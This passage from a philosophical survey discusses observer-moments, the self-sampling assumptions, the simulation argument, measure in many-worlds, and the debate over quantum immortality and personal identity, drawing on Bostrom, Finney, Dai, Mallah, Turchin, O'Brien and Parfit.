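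Bostrom made a stronger argument in 2006, based on the freak observers that an infinite universe would contain. If duplicates added no experience, nobody could cause any pain, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Measurements would also stop being evidence, since the experience of reading 2.7 kelvin and the experience of reading 3.1 would each exist once. This is a serious problem for what Finney said in 1999, but not for his later view that two identical brains produce a single moment with more measure. On that view, hurting somebody increases the measure of a painful moment, whether or not the result is called a second experience.

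### Are you living in a simulation?

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it becomes "posthuman", posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom had already introduced the SSSA by then, but his simulation argument counts observers rather than moments. Its central quantity, also used in the critique *Simulation Argument errors*, is the fraction of observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations. Bostrom supports the argument by saying that if people bet that they are wherever "almost all people are", almost everyone will win (quoted in *A Problem for the Simulation Hypothesis*). In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a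 newer version that also compares numbers of simulated and unsimulated beings.

Whether you count people or moments makes little difference if simulations cover whole lives, but it can make a big difference if they don't. Suppose one unsimulated person lives for 80 years and 99 simulated people live for one year each. Then 99 per cent of the observers are simulated, but only about 55 per cent of the experience is (99 of 179 years). Weighting by measure could change the answer again. If the simulated moments each took 10 more bits to find, they would have only about 0.1 per cent of the total measure. So with the same facts, you could be nearly certain that you are simulated, unsure, or nearly certain that you aren't, depending on which method you use.

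Jesse Mazer stated the idea in terms of moments, in the discussion that followed Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007). If a vast future civilisation spends many of its observer-moments simulating the past, your moment could be typical even though you seem to live early in history. You would be wrong about how many people had come before you, and the doomsday argument would no longer show that the end was near. Mazer also imagined that future minds might merge by replaying each other's whole lives from birth, so the lives of the first people uploaded would be repeated many times. Both ideas assume that rerun moments count in addition to the originals.

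### Problems with the measure

Finney never solved a problem with the theory that he considered serious and again credited to Dai. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, a program that finds you has to specify your branch as well as your place and time. There are so many branches that spelling out your experience directly would take fewer bits. A many-worlds universe would then contribute almost nothing to your measure. The program can use any branch that contains the same moment, but Finney doubted that there were enough of those to help.

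He saw two possible solutions and liked neither. Perhaps people like us are somehow so inevitable that we exist in most branches. Or perhaps many-worlds is false, and most of our measure comes from universes with a single history. But a program that stored the outcome of every random event in that history would be enormous, so a short one would have to generate the outcomes from a formula. Every accident that led to your birth would then have followed from a small number fixed before the Big Bang.

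Christiano was more hopeful. He thought the number of ways to specify a moment might match the Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities, and was prepared to tentatively reject this version of the theory if it didn't. He hadn't done the calculation when he wrote this.

The universal prior also depends on which universal computer you choose, because the length of a program depends on the language you write it in. The priors of any two computers agree to within a constant factor, because you can always add a translator, but a 100-bit translator allows them to differ by a factor of 2^100. Finney hoped that one computer would eventually turn out to be the natural choice. Paddy Leahy distrusted the whole procedure, since you can get any answer you like by picking the right measure. He suspected that if we lived in an obviously complicated universe, people would be writing papers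 arguing that it is natural to favour complexity.

### Why Dai gave it up

Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1* begins with a mad scientist who has uploaded you to a computer. He rolls a ten-sided die and will support your family if you correctly guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical, so they all give the same answer.

The die has ten equally likely outcomes. There are 91 copies of you if it lands on 0 and one copy if it lands on any other number, so the ASSA gives a probability of 91/100 that it landed on 0. But Dai would still guess that it didn't, because that answer supports his family in nine universes out of ten, and the number of copies of him makes no difference to his family.

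Finney replied that if the copies went their separate ways for a few days, there would be 91 different people in one universe, and it would be compelling to think that you were probably one of them. You would still guess "not 0" for your family's sake. So ignoring the 0.91 when you choose doesn't show that it's wrong. Dai answered, "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?"

Finney seems to be right that the example doesn't refute the ASSA, because the scientist pays once per universe, not once per copy. Stathis Papaioannou pointed out in the same discussion that a selfish reward would change the problem. If every copy that guessed correctly received a treat, guessing 0 would please 91 copies and guessing "not 0" only nine. Dai's case is stronger if he is saying that the probability is unnecessary. In both versions, you can work out what to do by looking at who benefits in each universe, without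 asking which copy you are. Dai had been moving toward this idea since at least 2001, when he suggested in *no need for anthropic reasoning* that you could decide by considering what would happen if all instances of you made the same choice.

In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai argued against using the universal distribution as the measure. He had found no reason to prefer one universal computer over the others, or to think that only computable universes exist. An AI that used this measure would keep believing that uncomputable things were impossible, whatever evidence it saw. He had raised a similar worry in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), about a device that could tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do. Moshe Looks replied that the AI could still believe in a device that worked for every program up to some enormous length. Dai also tried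 a measure based on set theory, but it had the same difficulties. He concluded that if you don't need to treat yourself as a random sample, you don't need an objective measure to sample from, and the weights can instead express how much you care about what happens in each universe.

When Christiano published his version in 2011, a commenter, whom Rice identifies as Dai, wrote that this had been his own main approach to anthropic reasoning "until I gave it up in favor of UDT". In UDT, or updateless decision theory, you choose the policy with the best consequences across all the possible worlds where someone is making your decision, without first working out which of those people you are. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019), Dai explained that he had moved away from the earlier theory before he developed UDT, so the 2007 posts are the best guide to his reasons.

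The change meant giving up the purpose Dai had earlier given measure. In January 1999, he had told Finney that measure was for explaining things, not for drawing conclusions from them. Knowing how the dealer shuffled won't help you play a hand you've already been dealt, but it does help to explain why you got those cards. In the same way, Finney's having more measure than some bug-eyed alien would help to explain why he was Finney. If measure only expresses how much you care about different universes, it can't explain that, or why the universe you see is so orderly.

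## Whether moments add up to a person: quantum immortality and personal identity

However you assign measure, it needn't stay the same throughout a person's life. The May 1999 post that named the Strong SSA gave two examples. In the first, you sit on a bomb and press the button, but the bomb doesn't go off. If many-worlds is true, it did go off in other branches, so your present moment may have much less measure than the one just before you pressed the button. In the second, a machine makes 100 identical copies of you. Until the copies diverge, they all have the same experience, which may have much more measure than your experience before the copying.

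You wouldn't notice either change. But people disagree about whether the drop in the first case is a way of dying or makes no difference as long as you survive in some branch. Quantum immortality is an extreme form of the second view. On this view, if every quantum outcome happens in some branch, some version of you lives through every danger, so you should always expect to find yourself surviving. Mallah writes in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) that Everett privately believed this, possibly as early as 1957. The physicist Max Tegmark made the thought experiment behind it famous forty years later.

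### Two ways of drawing a moment

The everything-list split into two camps over this. One used the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), which treats your present moment as drawn from all moments, weighted by measure. The other used the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), which starts from your present moment and treats your next one as drawn from its possible successors.

Suppose a device kills you with probability 1/2 in each of ten rounds. Count one moment at the start and one after each round. The first has a measure of 1, the second 1/2, and so on down to 1/1,024 after the tenth round. The total is

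$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots + \frac{1}{1024} = \frac{2047}{1024}$$

so the last moment has only 1/2,047 of the measure. On the ASSA, you would be very surprised to find yourself there. On the RSSA, the branches where you died contain no next moment for you, so at every round your next moment is certain to be one in which you survived.

Mallah, the ASSA's fiercest defender, called it a tautology and the RSSA an error in an exchange with Standish in August 1999. His best argument is that an experience's measure determines how common it is. Branches don't physically affect one another, so deaths in other branches can't add any consciousness to the branch where you survive.

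Standish's best argument is that observers live in time, and he found it hard to conceive of a conscious being without it. If you are thirty and want to know what you will experience next, being four isn't one of the possibilities, however much measure four-year-olds have. You want the probability of each outcome given your current state, which is also what physicists calculate when they predict a measurement.

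List members didn't all mean the same thing by these terms. For Mallah and Finney, the ASSA covered everyone's moments. In July 2000, Standish defined the ASSA's reference class as all of one individual's moments since birth, and the RSSA's as all the future moments adjacent to a given one. He concluded that both were special cases of Bostrom's SSSA, and that people argued because they were posing their questions incorrectly. The RSSA doesn't quite fit, because Bostrom's rule treats your present moment as a sample from a class that includes it, and a class of future moments doesn't.

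Mazer thought you could accept both assumptions. In a discussion in June 2005, he compared observer-moments to tanks that constantly pump water into one another. The amount of water in a tank is the absolute probability of that moment, and the share it pumps into another tank is the probability that the other tank's moment comes next. If every tank gains water as fast as it loses it, the two sets of probabilities are consistent.

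Mazer saw that this would imply something like "immortality with amnesia". Your experience would never stop, but a typical moment wouldn't include memories of being immensely old, so at some point you would have to forget your life and perhaps drift into somebody else's. Standish replied that although the two measures were compatible, the two principles were not, because under the RSSA only the first moment of a life is drawn according to the absolute measure.

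Mazer's tanks have no drain, so the comparison also assumes that all the water leaving one moment arrives at another. Mallah denies this and would say that when the device kills you in half of the branches, half of the water is gone.

### Why you aren't extremely old

Mallah's main argument against quantum immortality, which he was already making in April 1999, is that if it were true, you should expect to be far older than you are.

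Suppose that everyone lives for 80 years and then, by lucky escapes, for a million more, with no loss of measure. Only about one in 12,500 of your moments would come in the first 80 years. If you were 99 per cent sure that this was true and then noticed you were still under 80, your confidence should fall below 1 per cent. If the extra life were infinite, an ordinary age would have a probability of zero. In a passage that Mallah quotes, Tegmark agreed that if the argument for immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet".

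Tegmark did not expect to live forever, because death is usually gradual. The thought experiment requires an abrupt switch from fully conscious to dead, but ageing brain cells fail little by little, so he expected his awareness to fade away. Mallah agreed that Tegmark wouldn't live forever but rejected his reason. He argued that a faded version of you in one branch does not affect a fully conscious version in another, and that you are mortal because the branches in which you are fully conscious have less and less measure as time passes.

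The argument from age works only against people who think measure stays constant. If the rounds in the example went on forever, there would be a survivor after every round, but the total measure would never reach 2, and more than half of it would belong to the starting moment. You would therefore expect to find yourself near the beginning, as you do. Mallah accepts that such a tail of very old survivors may exist, but he doesn't think it counts as immortality.

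Standish (2009), in *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, called the paper disappointing and said its argument would also predict that we should be newborn babies, because you branch into more and more versions as you grow up, and each has far less measure than you had as a baby. Mallah answered that if you split into *N* versions, each has on average 1/*N* of your original measure, so together they have all of it. In the same thread, Papaioannou asked why he was an adult, given that some people die between the ages of four and thirty. But those deaths make being an adult only slightly less likely. If 97 per cent of four-year-olds live to thirty, being thirty is 97 per cent as likely as being four.

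Standish gave a better reply in 2000. He thought the ASSA was the wrong tool for predicting what age you will find yourself to be, because age is part of what distinguishes your moments from one another. On the RSSA, everybody starts at birth and passes through every age, so anyone who will live to a thousand must first be thirty, and you can't infer anything about how much longer you will live from being thirty now.

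Standish called Mallah's argument "doomsday style", and the comparison seems right, since the argument replaces the human race with one person and birth rank with age. Bostrom lets you escape the doomsday argument through your choice of reference class, so you can escape Mallah's by leaving the moments of thousand-year-olds out of the class. Mallah considered his argument "far more reliable than any of our theories of physics", but it is only as reliable as his view that the class should include all observers.

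### Whether less measure means a loss

The argument from age concerns what you should believe about your future. Whether you should mind losing measure is a separate question, which Mallah and Finney debated in November 1998. Mallah said that surviving in only some branches was like having 100 copies of yourself and losing 50, which for all practical purposes is a 50 per cent chance of being killed. Finney replied that if the copies were identical, you would still be alive, because only one consciousness had ever been running in the 100 brains.

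Finney imagined a conscious program running in step on 100 computers. If you connected every point in each computer to the matching points in the others, you would have one computer with many spare parts, and the program wouldn't feel anything if you removed half of them. He then replaced the connections with variable resistors, so you could gradually turn the single machine back into 100 separate ones. He didn't think there could be an exact resistance at which one mind became many.

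Mallah could agree that the remaining program would feel nothing, but in his 2009 paper he tries to show that something is lost anyway. If the device took a few minutes to kill its victims, some copies would be unharmed while others were dying, and the experiment would obviously have been a bad idea. Once the dying copies were dead, the survivors would be in exactly the same physical state as if the deaths had been instantaneous, so a quick death can't leave things any better.

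He thinks people miss this because they confuse measure with probability. He defines the effective probability of an outcome as the measure of seeing it divided by the total measure. After ten rounds, the survivors have a measure of 1/1,024. Their effective probability is 1 because that is now also the total measure, even though the other 1,023/1,024 has not been replaced.

If the surviving branch had as much consciousness as there was before the experiment, then every ordinary quantum measurement, such as measuring a particle's spin, would double the amount of consciousness, because it leaves you alive in both branches.

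Bostrom had given a shorter answer in 2000. He wrote that if many-worlds is true, we should reinterpret wanting something to happen as wanting a high amplitude for the branches where it happens (amplitude is the quantity whose square gives a branch its measure). With that change, "we may continue as if nothing had happened". The advice is sensible, but it concerns our desires and leaves open what we should expect. A person who wants only to have some future experience, in however few branches, could ignore it.

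*Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) describes Bob, who asks a friend to buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $1,000, and then takes a sleeping pill. If the ticket loses, the friend kills him in his sleep. If Bob counts all ten equally likely branches, the arrangement is worth $100 to him at best. If he counts only the branches in which he wakes up, it is worth $1,000. But for a mother who needed the money for her child's medical treatment, the same arrangement would be a terrible mistake, because in nine branches out of ten the child would end up with neither the treatment nor a mother. Turchin thinks most human values are like hers, and he calls them "world-caring".

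Turchin still defends a form of immortality, which he defines as every one of your observer-moments having at least one successor, so that there is no last one. This doesn't require quantum mechanics, because a large and varied enough universe will contain a copy of you who escapes whatever kills you here. But that copy's survival has to count as yours. If survival requires an unbroken chain of causes, a distant copy's survival isn't yours, though a quantum branch's might be.

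Turchin argues that forgetting can make up for the loss of measure. Two people called Alice have the same memories, except that one remembers her first cup as green and the other as yellow. If both forget the colour, they are having the same moment, with twice the measure either had before. Each further forgotten bit doubles the measure again, so forgetting 1,000 bits would compensate for 1,000 rounds with the device. Turchin admits that by this reasoning you could increase your measure by hitting yourself on the head with a stone. A simpler objection is that forgetting only pools the measure the Alices already had, so if one of them dies, half of the total is still lost.

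Nobody in this debate should be taken as recommending the experiment. Mallah wrote his paper partly because he feared that people would act on the idea. Turchin thinks that if the idea is true, it is one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because the person would survive with terrible injuries. He cites the philosopher David Lewis, who concluded that we should all expect to live forever in an increasingly damaged state.

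### The price of rejecting immortality

O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) argues that many-worlds theorists can't reject quantum immortality as easily as they think. His targets believe in little beyond the universal quantum state. They include the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, and perhaps the philosopher David Papineau. To simplify the case, he considers only deaths that occur at the instant of branching. With any delay, some doomed versions of you would still be alive after the branching, wondering which branch they were in, and would have no reason to feel safe.

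He first asks whether surviving would be evidence for many-worlds. Papineau says it wouldn't. Many-worlds guarantees that somebody survives, but you have learned that *you* survived, which is no more likely on many-worlds than on any other theory. O'Brien points out that the philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning to argue that a multiverse doesn't explain why our universe is suitable for life, since other universes don't make it any more likely that *this* one would be suitable. So anyone who accepts Papineau's argument should also give up the multiverse explanation, although Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown some sympathy for it.

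O'Brien also thinks that Papineau needs a suspicious notion of "you". If being you consists only of physical and psychological facts, then "I am the survivor" is a tautology after the experiment, because there is nobody else for "I" to refer to. To learn something from it, you would need to have been a particular one of two identical people all along, and theorists like Carroll don't believe in such hidden identities.

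The observer-moment view seems to avoid this problem. Mallah imagines that 200 out of ten billion people try the experiment once and about 100 survive. A randomly chosen person has about a 100 in ten billion chance of being a survivor whether there is one world or many, so surviving isn't evidence for either. This calculation compares you with everyone else who exists and doesn't depend on who you were before the experiment. O'Brien's tautology arises only if the survivor is the only person you could have been.

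This argument depends on there being some survivors in a single world. Turchin notes that after enough rounds there would probably be none. With 200 people and 20 rounds, the chance of even one survivor is about 1 in 5,000. Mallah accepts that in the limiting case, where you were the only observer who ever existed, your continued survival would be evidence for many-worlds. But he adds that another round would still halve your remaining measure.

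O'Brien then asks whether you should expect to survive a future experiment. He thinks this is a question about values. You can care about all future branches, or only about those that contain a successor of yours, and physics doesn't determine which. Mallah similarly concedes that no utility function is correct or incorrect, though he reports that every believer he talked to turned out to want more measure.

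To break the tie, O'Brien tells a story in which physicists discover that fusion reactors have been triggering vacuum decay, a collapse of space that would kill everyone instantly and without warning. According to the theory, everyone should have died within minutes, yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. People are terrified at first, but after decades of safe and comfortable life most of them stop worrying. O'Brien takes this as a reason to prefer the view they come to hold. This is the weakest part of his paper, because the only people left to get used to the danger are those in the tiny fraction of branches where it hasn't killed them, and they would become just as calm if they were wrong.

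### Moments without persons

Much of this disagreement is about what connects one moment to the next. Finney's May 2005 post, which calls observer-moments our raw experiences, was a reply to Lee Corbin. Corbin preferred what he called the "atoms and processes" model, in which we are three-dimensional creatures in a world governed by the laws of physics. He said he had no need of the observer-moment hypothesis, echoing what Laplace is supposed to have told Napoleon about God.

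Finney wanted to keep the world. In his picture, worlds contain observers and observers consist of moments, but one moment can belong to many observers and one observer can exist in many worlds. Observers diverge whenever they learn something and merge whenever they forget something. If you have completely forgotten what you had for breakfast one day years ago, a version of you who had toast and a version who had cereal may both have led to your present moment. That moment has many pasts and many futures. You exist in every world consistent with what you observe, because an observer contains much less information than a world does.

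To make a decision, Finney would look at the future moments he identified with and weigh them by their measure. This combines the two camps' methods, since it uses an absolute measure over all moments but considers only your own successors. It also reintroduces persons, because you have to decide which moments to identify with.

Corbin is right that ordinary predictions don't require any of this. But his model still leaves the questions observer-moments were meant to answer. Mr. Amnesiac is a three-dimensional creature in a physical world, and he still has to work out which room he is in. You can use moments to reason about that without thinking they are more fundamental than atoms.

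Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), reached a similar view of persons without appealing to a multiverse. He imagines a machine that scans you on Earth, destroys your body and builds an exact copy on Mars. As O'Brien explains, Parfit holds that once you know all the physical and psychological facts, there is no further fact about whether the person on Mars is you. In his view, what matters is psychological continuity, such as the links between your present memories and intentions and those of a later person.

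Parfit agrees with the observer-moment theorists that a person isn't something beyond the experiences. But he thinks what matters in survival is continuity, which is a relation between moments, so a single moment leaves it out. He also doesn't treat your present moment as a random sample. Both sides of the immortality debate can use his view. Mallah, who also doesn't think identity over time is fundamental, says that no self exists to move into the surviving branch. O'Brien says that continuity is unbroken as long as one successor remains. Parfit treats all successors equally, but that doesn't settle whether having fewer of them is worse.

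A more recent school in philosophy applies the same idea to rationality. Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), and Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), argue that what you should believe at a given time depends only on your state of mind then. For Moss, being a rational person just means being rational at each moment. Hedden adds that your beliefs about what you thought yesterday should influence you in the same way as your beliefs about what someone else thinks. He is partly motivated by cases like Parfit's, where you shouldn't have to solve a puzzle about identity before you can know what to believe.

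In 1998, Dai preferred observer-instants for a similar reason, that he had only his current experience and memories to go on. But Hedden and Moss are concerned with which facts make a belief rational. Their view doesn't tell you to count moments, weight them or treat yourself as drawn from them, so you could accept it and still reject both the ASSA and the RSSA.

One of Bostrom's results is easier to accept if rationality concerns only single moments. In the incubator thought experiment, the black-bearded man's bets before and after the lights come on add up to a guaranteed loss. On this view, the loss needn't show that he was irrational at either moment, just as a loss shared by two people with different information doesn't show that one of them was irrational.
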